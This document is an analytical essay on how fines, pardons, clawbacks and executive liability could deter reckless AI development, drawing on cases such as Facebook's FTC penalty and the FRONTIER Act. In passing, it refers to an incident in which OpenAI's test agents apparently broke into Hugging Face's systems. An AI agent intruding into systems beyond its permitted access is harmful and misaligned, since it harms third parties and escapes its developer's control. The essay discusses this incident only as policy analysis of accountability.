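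The agencies gave reasons for dropping the cryptocurrency cases. An April 2025 Justice Department memo, "Ending Regulation by Prosecution", told prosecutors not to pursue trading platforms for their users' crimes, and to close investigations that did not fit the new approach. When the SEC dropped its Coinbase suit, it said that it wanted to rewrite its rules for the industry and was not judging the merits of the case. That is a respectable argument, since companies had complained for years that the SEC was suing them instead of telling them what the rules were. But the SEC dropped the suit before it had written the new rules, so for a time the companies faced neither lawsuits nor new rules.

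Claypool found that a third of the corporations had ties to the administration, such as donations to Trump's inauguration. These ties are limited evidence of favoritism, because large companies often donate to inaugurations and the report gives no matching figure for companies whose cases continued. Some of the cancellations also had ordinary explanations. For example, the Federal Trade Commission dropped its challenge to Microsoft's purchase of Activision after a court refused to block the deal. Claypool also warns that an investigation does not prove wrongdoing, and that another administration might not have brought every case.

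His estimate that companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties needs more caution. More than half of it comes from the cryptocurrency company Ripple, which paid $125 million after the SEC had sought $1.95 billion. But a judge had set the lower figure in August 2024, while Biden was still president. Another 21 percent is restitution that prosecutors sought from Trevor Milton but no court had ordered. Without those two items, about $600 million remains. Claypool included only the clearest cases, so the true figure could still be higher.

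### Civil suits that ended after clemency

The SEC had sued Milton; Carlos Watson, the founder of Ozy Media; and Devon Archer, an investor convicted over the same tribal bond scheme as Jason Galanis. Trump granted clemency to all three, and the SEC then dropped its civil suits without collecting penalties or repayments for investors. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Enforcers Ease Up on Fraudsters After Trump Criminal Pardons* (2026) notes that the president's decisions did not legally require the SEC to do so.

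The SEC declined to give Bloomberg Law an explanation. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that the agency is moving resources towards the most harmful misconduct, "particularly fraud". The Watson case seems to fit that description, since the SEC had alleged that a colleague, on Watson's instructions, impersonated a YouTube executive on a call with Goldman Sachs. A spokesperson for Milton said that the SEC had contacted the defence first and that dismissal was the just result.

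Liz Oyer, the former pardon attorney, says in partial defense of the SEC that wiping out a conviction leaves the agency with more to prove on its own. This could explain its decisions on Milton and Archer, who received pardons, but it explains the Watson decision less well, because his commutation left the conviction in place. Richard Painter, a law professor who was an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, thinks the agency did not want to anger the president. He is guessing from outside the agency, but his explanation fits all three cases.

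The SEC did keep pursuing some of the people around them. Months after Trump pardoned the billionaire Joseph Lewis, two pilots who had worked for Lewis agreed to pay about $200,000 each over insider trading. Lewis had reached his own $1.6 million settlement with the SEC before the pardon, and the timing made a difference, as it did with BitMEX's unpaid fine.

Investors can still bring private suits, and Painter doubts that a pardon would protect anyone from them. Milton is trying to use his pardon to support a $70 million claim in Nikola's bankruptcy. Shant Karnikian, a lawyer who tracks clemency, expects career staff to avoid starting cases that might take two or three years and then disappear. If Karnikian is right, forgiveness also makes investigations of other companies less likely.

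### What this means for AI penalties

Even where a pardon can't cancel a civil penalty, someone has to sue for it. If California's attorney general decides not to act on a breach of SB 53, the developer pays no penalty, and the decision might never become public. A federal agency could likewise decline to seek civil penalties under the FRONTIER Act. State attorneys general might still act, however, and a settlement with one government does not always bind another.

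The experience of Milton, Watson and Archer suggests that if a developer faced both a federal prosecution and a federal civil suit, a president who forgave the crime would probably end the civil suit as well.

If a reckless test caused a serious accident and federal prosecutors charged the developer, they would probably offer it a deferred prosecution agreement to protect everyone who relied on its models. A monitor with access to test results might matter more than the payment. A three-year agreement would cover several generations of models, and a monitor who understood them could warn the government before the next accident. The Boeing non-prosecution agreement is a discouraging precedent because prosecutors gave up independent monitoring.

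The self-reporting policy could be useful for AI, where regulators have few other ways to learn what happens inside a laboratory. It would also give companies a financial stake in disputes about timing. Suppose prosecutors had found a federal crime in the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI's monitoring had caught the intrusion and the company had promptly told the department, it might have avoided charges altogether. If it had come forward only because Hugging Face had found the agents first and was likely to go public, prosecutors could have treated it as a near miss, as they did Extreme Networks. OpenAI and California already disagree about whether OpenAI or Hugging Face discovered the intrusion.

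A legislature could make this kind of forgiveness harder to hide by requiring an attorney general to publish reasons for closing an AI case, or by requiring a judge's approval for a settlement. The judge would have the power to refuse, as British judges do and O'Connor did not. Neither rule would force an unwilling official to sue.

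## When a fine is only a cost of doing business

Even without forgiveness, a company may pay a fine in full and still come out ahead, because breaking the rule earned it more.

### Prices and sanctions

Lawyers and economists often call a fine a price when it is only a cost of doing business. The distinction between a price and a sanction comes from Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is what people pay for doing something the law permits, while a sanction is a punishment for doing something the law forbids. A factory that pays a tax on its emissions may emit as much as it is willing to pay for, but a drunk driver who pays a fine is still forbidden to drive drunk.

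A fine can be either a price or a sanction. As Living Economics summarizes the argument, a price depends only on the harm done, while a sanction also rises with intent and repetition. Parking fines rarely go up for repeat offenders, so most judges treat them as prices. By this test, the penalties for AI developers in New York and Illinois are sanctions, because the maximum triples after the first violation. California's maximum doesn't rise with repeat violations, so its penalty looks more like a price.

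Prices work well when officials can estimate the harm and companies know best what the activity is worth to them. They suit reckless AI development badly because nobody can put a reliable figure on a catastrophe, and the developer probably couldn't pay it anyway. Cooter also allows for people who obey a reasonable law without weighing the penalty, for whom its exact size matters less. This is less reassuring for large companies, which employ people to compare penalties with profits.

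### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pickups at ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

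The six centres averaged 8 late pickups a week each before the fine and 16 while it was in force. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but late pickups still averaged 19 over the last four weeks. At the other four centres, the average fell gradually from 10 to 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that parents had felt they were imposing on a kind teacher, until the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. The other is that parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced. Before that, they had to guess what would happen if they were late too often, because the contract did not mention lateness, and a centre might even have expelled the child.

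The second explanation applies more easily to companies. No developer yet knows what a court would do to it after a serious AI accident. If the first penalty under California's SB 53 turned out to be $1 million, every developer would revise its guess, and a tougher attorney general might struggle to restore the old uncertainty.

The experiment is still a weak basis for predictions about companies. The fine was tiny, and parents knew the staff would notice if they were late, whereas a developer can hope to hide a breach. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would work. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in an online survey and found the opposite effect. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine. What people expect to do is weaker evidence than what they actually do, but the survey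 is a reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

In 2012 Facebook settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, by promising not to mislead users about privacy. In 2018, news reports revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on millions of Facebook users. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken its promise, and in July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, which was 9 percent of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion.

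Facebook had already set aside $3 billion and warned that the total might reach $5 billion, which Quartz put at less than 1 percent of the company's market value. The shares closed up 1.8 percent on the day the settlement leaked, according to Reuters' *U.S. regulators approve $5 billion Facebook settlement over privacy issues* (2019). The rise added roughly $10 billion to the company's value, twice the penalty. It doesn't show that investors thought the fine cost nothing, because they had expected it and the settlement removed the risk of something worse. The shares rose again after the formal announcement on 24 July, but *Facebook Earnings* (Kelleher, 2019) credits better-than-expected growth.

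The FTC's three Republicans voted for the settlement and its two Democrats voted against it (Common Dreams, 2019). In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), one of the Democrats argued that a penalty should exceed whatever the company gained by breaking the law. In 2012 the FTC had fined Google $22.5 million, more than five times the company's estimated gains of $4 million. The majority did not estimate Facebook's gains. Chopra thought they were probably well above $5 billion, though he did not publish a calculation either.

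Chopra also objected to what Facebook got for its money. The FTC gave up all claims that the company had violated the 2012 order, including claims over violations it did not know about. It also released Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, though the majority cited no testimony from any of them. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, warned that the new order would not restrict how Facebook collected or used data, according to MIT Technology Review. If both dissenters were right, Facebook paid to settle an unknown number of violations and was allowed to continue its business.

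The majority had reasonable grounds for its position. *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky* (2019) points out that the penalty was more than 15 times the FTC's previous privacy record and more than twice what a European regulator could have imposed under EU privacy law. Chopra replied that several violations over several years could have cost Facebook far more in Europe. He accepted that a trial would have been risky for the FTC, but thought Facebook faced risks too.

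The statutory maximum did not settle the argument, because it allowed a total that no court would have awarded. The FTC could ask for up to $42,530 per violation, or $3.7 trillion if each of the 87 million users whose data reached Cambridge Analytica counted as a violation. SB 53 also sets its maximum per violation, so developers may learn just as little from its theoretical total about the fine they would actually face.

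By December 2019, 45 states were investigating Facebook over competition and data protection, and the FTC had opened its own antitrust inquiry. *FTC Democrat Tells States* (Brody and Larson, 2019) reported that Chopra told the state attorneys general it was now up to them to act. A federal judge approved the $5 billion settlement in 2020. In 2023, the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order as well, which Meta denied.

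### Budgeting for a fine

Outsiders rarely see a company compare a fine with the profits of breaking a rule, but a 2025 Reuters investigation found Meta doing so with scam ads. The investigation won a Pulitzer Prize and appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to one internal document, Meta was certain it would be fined over scam ads and expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to another, it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost.

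In this case, Meta expected regulators to penalize it. The penalty was too small to deter the company, so ending clemency would not have helped. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted picture, and denied that the company's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

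To deter suspected scammers, Meta charged them more for ads. It banned them only if its software calculated at least a 95 percent chance that they were committing fraud. Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. If so, a price can reduce bad conduct, but Meta also earned money from the advertisers who paid it.

On 23 July 2026, the European Commission, which will also enforce the EU's AI rules, fined Google €890 million (about $1 billion). According to Stanciuc (2026), *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, the fine was for favouring Google's own search results and restricting developers in its app store. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so the fine was about 0.3 percent of that year's revenue, or roughly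 one day's worth.

The Commission had announced the fine but had not necessarily collected it. A company that challenges an EU fine in court can provide a bank guarantee instead of paying, which may delay payment for years, although the bank must pay if the company loses. AFP's *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026) also described a risk of worse relations with Washington, and that risk might give the Commission a reason to compromise.

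### Can lost reputation do the work of a fine?

Fines alone may understate what misconduct costs a company. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, and fewer than half paid any. But on average a company lost 38 percent of its market value when news of its misreporting came out.

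Karpoff and colleagues attribute about a quarter of that loss to the correction of share prices that had been too high, and 9 percent to expected legal penalties. They treat the remaining two thirds as lost reputation, meaning the fall in future profits as customers, suppliers and lenders demand better terms or go elsewhere. By this estimate, lost reputation cost companies more than seven and a half times as much as legal penalties.

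A presidential pardon doesn't repair a company's reputation, so companies might suffer this loss even under a friendly administration. The loss still depends partly on enforcement, because the study covers companies that the authorities caught. If an agency drops a case before publishing its evidence, customers may never learn what happened.

The result probably does not carry over to AI developers. False accounts often mislead investors and lenders whom the company will need again, whereas a reckless AI test may harm strangers, as pollution does. In 2005 Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies caught breaking environmental law lost market value about equal to the legal penalties they faced, with little sign of a further reputational loss.

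Some AI customers, such as a bank that gives a developer's agents access to its systems, will want to know if those agents have broken into another company. But the bank may have few alternatives if it wants the most capable model. OpenAI's spokesperson described loss of control as a problem common to every major lab, which would give the bank little reason to switch. Reputation probably deters failures that hurt paying customers better than it deters risks to everyone else.

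### How large are the AI fines?

The FRONTIER Act's top tier would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The table compares several maximum penalties with $5 billion in annual revenue and with the revenue of Meta, which trains its own frontier models. Reuters reported that Meta took in about $90 billion in the first half of 2025, a pace of $180 billion a year.

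| Penalty | Total | Share of $5 billion | Share of $180 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation at $1 million | $1 million | 0.02% | 0.0006% |
| One repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.06% | 0.002% |
| FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| FRONTIER Act, $10 million a day for defying a 90-day emergency order | $900 million | 18% | 0.5% |
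| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $150 million or $5.4 billion | 3% | 3% |

Even for the smaller company, a single state penalty is trivial. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the state laws as capping total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million, which is the reading a developer would prefer. If a court instead counted each violation separately, it would have to find at least 100 at California's rate for the total to reach 2 percent of $5 billion.

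The daily penalties are more serious for a company near the threshold. Spending $10 billion over three years comes to about $9 million a day, so a penalty of $1 million a day would add 11 percent to its AI budget. The penalty for defying an emergency order would more than double that budget. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, the order would lapse after 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary made a fresh finding of risk, so the penalty would also stop growing if a new Secretary declined to make one.

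A fine of $10 million a day is about 2 percent of Meta's daily revenue. A fine set as a share of revenue avoids this problem because it grows with the company. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, exceeds a year of the FRONTIER Act's ordinary daily penalty once a company's annual revenue passes about $12 billion.

Anthropic, which would have to obey such a law itself, proposed fines of this kind in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company wants civil penalties that are based on global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. Quartz gives the thresholds for coverage as $500 million in AI-related revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. A company could meet the spending threshold while earning almost nothing, and a fine based on its revenue would then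 be too small to deter it. The EU deals with this by setting an alternative maximum fine of €15 million, though that is small compared with a $1 billion research budget.

### Which kind of fine withstands forgiveness?

Disgorgement is an order to give up the profits made by breaking the law. California is seeking it from OpenAI, and Chopra wanted the FTC to combine it with a civil penalty against Facebook. He assumed that the FTC Act allowed a federal court to order it, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision he relied on does not. A federal AI law would therefore need to authorize disgorgement clearly.

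Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue can gain $200 million by breaking a rule for a year, and the chance of a sanction, p, is 60 percent, as in the early-release example above. The last three columns show the expected penalty at different values of the forgiveness probability, f. The expected penalty must exceed $200 million to deter the developer.

| Type of penalty | Amount | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 |
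|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | $1 million | $0.6 million | $0.3 million | $0.1 million |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | $219 million | $110 million | $44 million |
| 3% of revenue | $600 million | $360 million | $180 million | $72 million |
| Disgorgement alone | $200 million | $120 million | $60 million | $24 million |
| Five times the gain | $1 billion | $600 million | $300 million | $120 million |

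The fixed cap fails to deter even if no penalty is ever forgiven. Disgorgement alone also fails, because a company that might escape it risks losing only what it gained. To deter, a penalty must be more than 1/(p × (1 − f)) times the gain, where p is the chance that it is imposed and f is the chance that it is then forgiven. With p at 0.6, that multiple is 1.7 if f is 0, 3.3 if f is 0.5 and 8.3 if f is 0.8. The FTC's 2012 fine against Google, at 5.6 times the gain, would deter if f were 0.5 but not if it were 0.8.

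Linking the fine to the gain therefore gives the most protection in this example, but gains are hard to measure. A developer that releases a model early may earn little from it at first, yet attract customers and investors who stay for years. Revenue is much easier to measure from the accounts. A legislature could combine the two by setting the maximum fine at a share of revenue or a multiple of the gain, whichever is higher.

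Each design can also be forgiven in a different way. A friendly official can reduce a daily penalty by agreeing that the breach lasted a week instead of a year, which looks like a finding of fact rather than mercy. A penalty that rises with repetition depends on the first violation staying on the record. Facebook settled in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing, and a developer that did the same might argue that its next violation was its first. Disgorgement may be the hardest to forgive openly, since few officials would want to argue that a company should keep illegal profits.

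No design in the table works when f reaches 0.8. The fine would have to be about $1.7 billion, or 8 percent of this developer's revenue, and a fine that large would give the company more reason to seek forgiveness.

### Who pays a large fine?

A large fine, like a conviction, can hurt people who had no part in the decision. Shareholders bear most of the fine. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60 percent of Facebook's votes in 2019, so the other shareholders could not have overruled him even if they had known about the violations.

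This objection is weakest against disgorgement, which takes only money the shareholders should never have had. It is stronger against a fine of several times the gain, particularly if the court has made a mistake. In *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, Block and Sidak argue against threatening price-fixers with enormous penalties that authorities will rarely enforce, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake legitimate business for collusion.

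Shareholders can still put pressure on managers if they expect to pay for an accident, and at AI developers many of the staff who run the tests own shares. But a founder with most of the votes can ignore that pressure. A larger fine then mainly punishes the other shareholders, who couldn't stop the founder, which is why Chopra thought the FTC should have investigated Zuckerberg's own role before releasing him from liability.

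## Individual liability: making executives answer personally

Facebook's $5 billion penalty affected Mark Zuckerberg only through his shares, which rose. Supporters of individual liability want the law to hold the person who made the decision responsible. They reason that people, not companies, make decisions, and that a company can pass a fine on to its shareholders but nobody can pass on a prison sentence or a ruined career. Tsetis (2026), who co-founded a supplement company and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, argues from experience in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that personal exposure makes a chief executive worry about risks that are missing from the safety checklist.

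### Testing the argument

People make a company's decisions, but in a large company it can be hard to tell which people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that thousands of people may contribute to an automated system, and that there may be no single person who intended or foresaw the harm an AI agent does. At OpenAI, one team saw the first warning in May and another handled the response in July. Some decisions are easier to trace, such as the one to resume testing in July.

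The claim about shareholders is strongest for hired managers. A founder who owns a tenth of the company bears a tenth of any fine, but a manager with few shares bears almost none. Suppose a manager will earn a $5 million bonus for releasing a model on time, and the chance of a sanction is 60 percent, as in the earlier examples. If the sanction were losing the bonus, it would cost the manager $3 million on average, so the manager would still gain by rushing. To deter the manager, the total penalty would have to exceed $8.3 million, or $16.7 million if there were also an even chance of forgiveness.

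Prison is the one penalty that a company cannot take on for its staff. When PG&E pleaded guilty to manslaughter, the judge fined it about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no executives. A company can sometimes reimburse an executive's fine. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allows this if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was criminal. Insurance for directors and officers usually pays for their lawyers too, at least until a court finds deliberate wrongdoing. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff or to insure against them.

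A company can also shift blame to lower-ranking employees. Before any senior executive lost pay, Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 employees over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission. *Jobs and Punishment* reports that only about a third of deferred prosecution agreements with public companies led to charges against individuals, mostly middle-ranking and junior employees. In the Boeing case, the person who stood trial was a technical pilot. Individual liability could therefore make things worse if the law lets prosecutors pursue only the most junior person whose emails are incriminating.

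### Officers who did not know

The responsible corporate officer doctrine avoids that problem by starting with senior executives. It comes from two Supreme Court cases on food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president over mislabelled and adulterated products, although the jury had failed to agree on whether the company itself was guilty. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant was John Park, who ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Its Baltimore warehouse had rats, and Park had delegated the cleaning. The Court still upheld his conviction, because the statute gave senior executives a "duty to implement measures that will insure that violations will not occur" (quoted by the Federalist Society).

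Prosecutors have to show that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not do so, but they don't have to show that the officer knew about it. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. According to Mondaq, the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act also refer to responsible corporate officers, so the idea extends beyond food and drugs.

Park's penalty was $50 on each of five counts. Later defendants have received harsher penalties. Three executives of the opioid maker Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007, which Ropes & Gray's *DOJ intensifies pressure against corporate executives in off label marketing arena* (2007) called a significant escalation. The health department then excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years, although an appeals court later told it to justify the length. Jack and Peter DeCoster, a father and son whose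 Iowa eggs gave thousands of people salmonella, each received three months in prison. Prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017) records that an appeals court upheld the sentences and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Prosecutions of executives under the responsible corporate officer doctrine are rare. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) identifies 13 prosecutions of drug and device executives since 2000, at six companies. All 13 ended in guilty pleas or convictions. In ten of them, prosecutors alleged that the executive had taken part in the misconduct, although the law did not require it. Officials had been warning since 2009 that such prosecutions would increase, according to Cooley's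 *The RCO Doctrine on the Rise*. A former government lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011) said prosecutors held back partly because they feared overuse would lead judges to look harder at the doctrine.

The restraint may also reflect unease about fairness. Wasserstein and Ellison (2022), in *No Walk in the Park*, object to prosecuting people who were neither involved in a violation nor aware of it, because criminal law normally requires a guilty mind. This objection is strong where prison is possible, weaker where the penalty is a modest fine, and weaker still where the executive ignored repeated warnings. The government had sent Park a letter about the Baltimore warehouse.

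### Signatures and official approval

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tried to make it harder for executives to plead ignorance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to sign a statement that its accounts are sound. Knowingly signing a false statement carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if done wilfully. Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the provision. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

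Criminal cases over false certifications have been uncommon since then. Having to sign may still make executives ask more questions first, but that is hard to measure. When the SEC first ordered executives of the largest companies to certify their accounts, in the summer of 2002, Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues found that share prices hardly reacted, apparently because investors learned little from the signatures.

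Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, goes further by settling in advance who is responsible for what. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but it dropped that requirement before regulators had used it. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail commits a separate offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison. This offence is probably the closest existing model for a crime of reckless AI development, but no prosecutor is known to have used it.

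Regulators have rarely used the civil powers either. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* found that the FCA had opened 64 investigations and taken one enforcement action, although the regime had covered 48,000 firms since December 2019. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* identifies the action as the 2018 fine of more than £642,000 on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. Staley had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. The 2023 case against Carlos Abarca, the former technology chief of TSB, is closer to what an AI developer's head of engineering might face. The Bank of England's regulatory arm fined him £81,620 over a botched computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts.

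The FCA opened 12 cases against senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and only one in the first ten months of 2024, according to figures obtained by HSF Kramer. Ashurst counted seven more between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them against chief executives. Few cases could mean that managers are behaving well. Nearly all the firms surveyed in a 2020 evaluation said that the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator.

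### Bars from office and deferred pay

A bar from office can end an executive's career without sending them to prison. The SEC can ask a court to ban someone from serving as a director or officer of a public company. It obtained 133 such bars in fiscal 2023 and 124 in fiscal 2024, making them by far the most frequently used of these sanctions. But someone barred from public companies may still run a private AI laboratory.

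Under deferred pay, a company holds back part of an executive's bonus for several years and can cancel it if something goes wrong. A clawback recovers pay that the executive has already received. After the fake accounts scandal, Wells Fargo's board took back or cancelled about $69 million awarded to its chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $67 million awarded to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, sums that few executives have lost in court.

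American law requires clawbacks of executive pay only after an accounting restatement. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have needed a policy for recovering executives' incentive pay in that case, whether or not the executive was at fault, and they cannot compensate the executive for the loss. An AI accident would not trigger the rule unless it led to a restatement. Britain's rules for banks also cover misconduct and failures of risk management, although regulators shortened the deferral period for senior bankers' bonuses in 2025.

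Lilian Chan and colleagues found that companies restated their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawbacks. They later found that some managers had switched from manipulating the accounts to raising reported earnings in other ways, such as cutting research spending. An AI clawback tied only to reported incidents might similarly reduce the number of reports without reducing the number of incidents.

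### Prison is easy to pardon

A federal prison sentence is the most frightening of these penalties and the easiest for a president to cancel. A pardon cannot give back time already served, so Changpeng Zhao's four months in prison were a real penalty. But a well-funded defendant can often stay free during an appeal and avoid prison entirely if a pardon comes before the appeal ends, as Trevor Milton did.

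The prospect of a pardon can make a clawback a stronger deterrent than prison, reversing the usual ranking of penalties. Suppose an executive would give up $20 million to avoid a prison sentence and sees a 10 percent chance of conviction. With no prospect of clemency, the threat of prison is equivalent to an expected loss of $2 million. If the executive puts the chance of a timely pardon at 80 percent, that falls to $400,000. An $8 million clawback, which no president can cancel, carries an expected loss of $800,000 at the same 10 percent chance.

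Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, favours prosecuting AI executives. Baker doubts that President Trump's Justice Department would do so in the public interest, but notes that the law extends beyond that department. The table lists who could forgive each kind of penalty.

| Penalty | What the executive could lose | Who can forgive it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal conviction as a responsible corporate officer | Up to a year in prison for a first food or drug offence | President; federal prosecutors |
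| Federal conviction for a false certification | Up to 20 years in prison | President; federal prosecutors |
| State conviction, such as for manslaughter | Prison | Local prosecutor; governor, or a state pardon board |
| SEC bar | The right to run a public company | SEC, by not seeking a bar; a court, by refusing or lifting one |
| Professional discipline | A licence to practise | The licensing body or court |
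| British fine or ban | Money; a career in finance | British regulators, or a tribunal on appeal |
| Clawback in an employment contract | Deferred pay and shares | Whoever holds the right to enforce it, usually the board |

A bar is more likely to survive a pardon if it rests on the person's conduct rather than the conviction. Elliott Abrams, a State Department official, pleaded guilty in 1991 to withholding information from Congress, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned him. The District of Columbia's highest court still publicly censured him as a lawyer because the pardon had not erased his conduct. SEC bars also rest on conduct, but the president appoints the commissioners. The SEC had asked a court to bar Milton from running public companies, but it abandoned that request when it dropped its case against him.

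A president cannot pardon state convictions, but an earlier federal case could still shield an AI executive from prosecution in California. The state's penal code gives a defence to anyone whom a federal court has already convicted or acquitted over the same act. An executive could therefore plead guilty to a minor federal charge, receive a pardon, and argue that California could no longer prosecute. New York changed a similar rule in October 2019 to allow prosecution after some pardons. Two months later, a judge there still threw out fraud charges against Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, who had not yet been pardoned. Unless California makes a similar change, its prosecutors would be wise to bring their case before federal prosecutors do.

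Clawbacks have a different weakness, because a board may be as friendly to a chief executive as any president. A founder with most of the votes can replace the directors who would have to enforce the contract. The contract could instead require an outside trustee to recover the pay when an independent assessor finds that the executive overrode a safety rule. The executive would have to agree to this before taking the job, so a regulator would probably need to insist on it.

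### What the FRONTIER Act would punish

The federal crime in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers less than its maximum sentence suggests. Under the bill, a person who wilfully violates an emergency order restricting a dangerous model faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. So does anyone who wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation. The bill doesn't define "person", but in federal statutes the word normally includes both companies and individuals.

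A chief executive who ordered staff to keep running a suspended model could therefore go to prison. An engineer who knowingly carried out the instruction might too, and an investor who pressed for it could be liable under the word "induces". Individuals who knew of the suspension order and helped break it could also owe the civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. That penalty is far larger than the criminal fine and probably harder to pardon, but nothing in the bill stops a company from reimbursing it.

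But an executive whose reckless development caused a disaster would commit no offence under this provision unless they had disobeyed an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. Nobody had issued such an order before the Hugging Face incident, so the provision would not have applied. State attorneys general could sue over the bill's reporting and assessment duties, but only the federal attorney general could enforce an emergency order. The same administration would decide whether to issue the order, whether to prosecute a violation and whether to pardon the offender.

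The bill also omits an easy form of personal accountability. It would require the lead auditor and the lead independent assessor to sign and certify their reports, but it would not require a similar certification from the developer's chief executive. The chief executive could certify, for example, that the published framework describes what the company does and that no known incident is missing from its reports. It would be much easier to prove that an executive knowingly signed a false statement than to prove recklessness.

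Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a harsher bill, which would amend the federal anti-hacking law to cover AI agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. It would also empower state attorneys general to act, and Murphy said that executives could face jail. Because the crime would still be federal, a president could pardon it no matter who prosecuted it, but a civil claim brought by a state would be safer from clemency. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says Hawley is at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House on the issue, which makes early passage unlikely.

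### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a crime that would need no prior order. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant had developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Using a system internally would count as deployment. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

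The model is a 2023 British law under which a large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud unless it had reasonable procedures in place. Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because the company has the evidence. The law could instead treat the AI as an employee and hold the company responsible for the AI's actions, but then the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. Slabe also rejects criminal liability without any defence, because careful laboratories would be convicted alongside negligent ones.

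If the harm in the Hugging Face incident was large enough for the offence to apply, the trial would be about whether OpenAI's test environment was reasonable, which is the right subject for a trial. The harm threshold would be hard to set, because a low one would cover trivial accidents and a high one would exclude near misses, which are often the best warning of something worse.

Slabe's offence applies only to companies. Slabe expects a conviction to reach the people behind the company through its shareholders' capital and its officers' careers and reputations, but the HSBC and Boeing cases suggest that this doesn't happen reliably. An individual version of the offence could apply to the executive who had authority over the test or release and failed to take reasonable precautions. It would reach a founder whom shareholders cannot remove, and it would still have force if the harm exceeded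 the company's assets. Slabe helped introduce laws of this kind in Australia, where an officer whose negligence causes a workplace death can face up to 25 years in prison.

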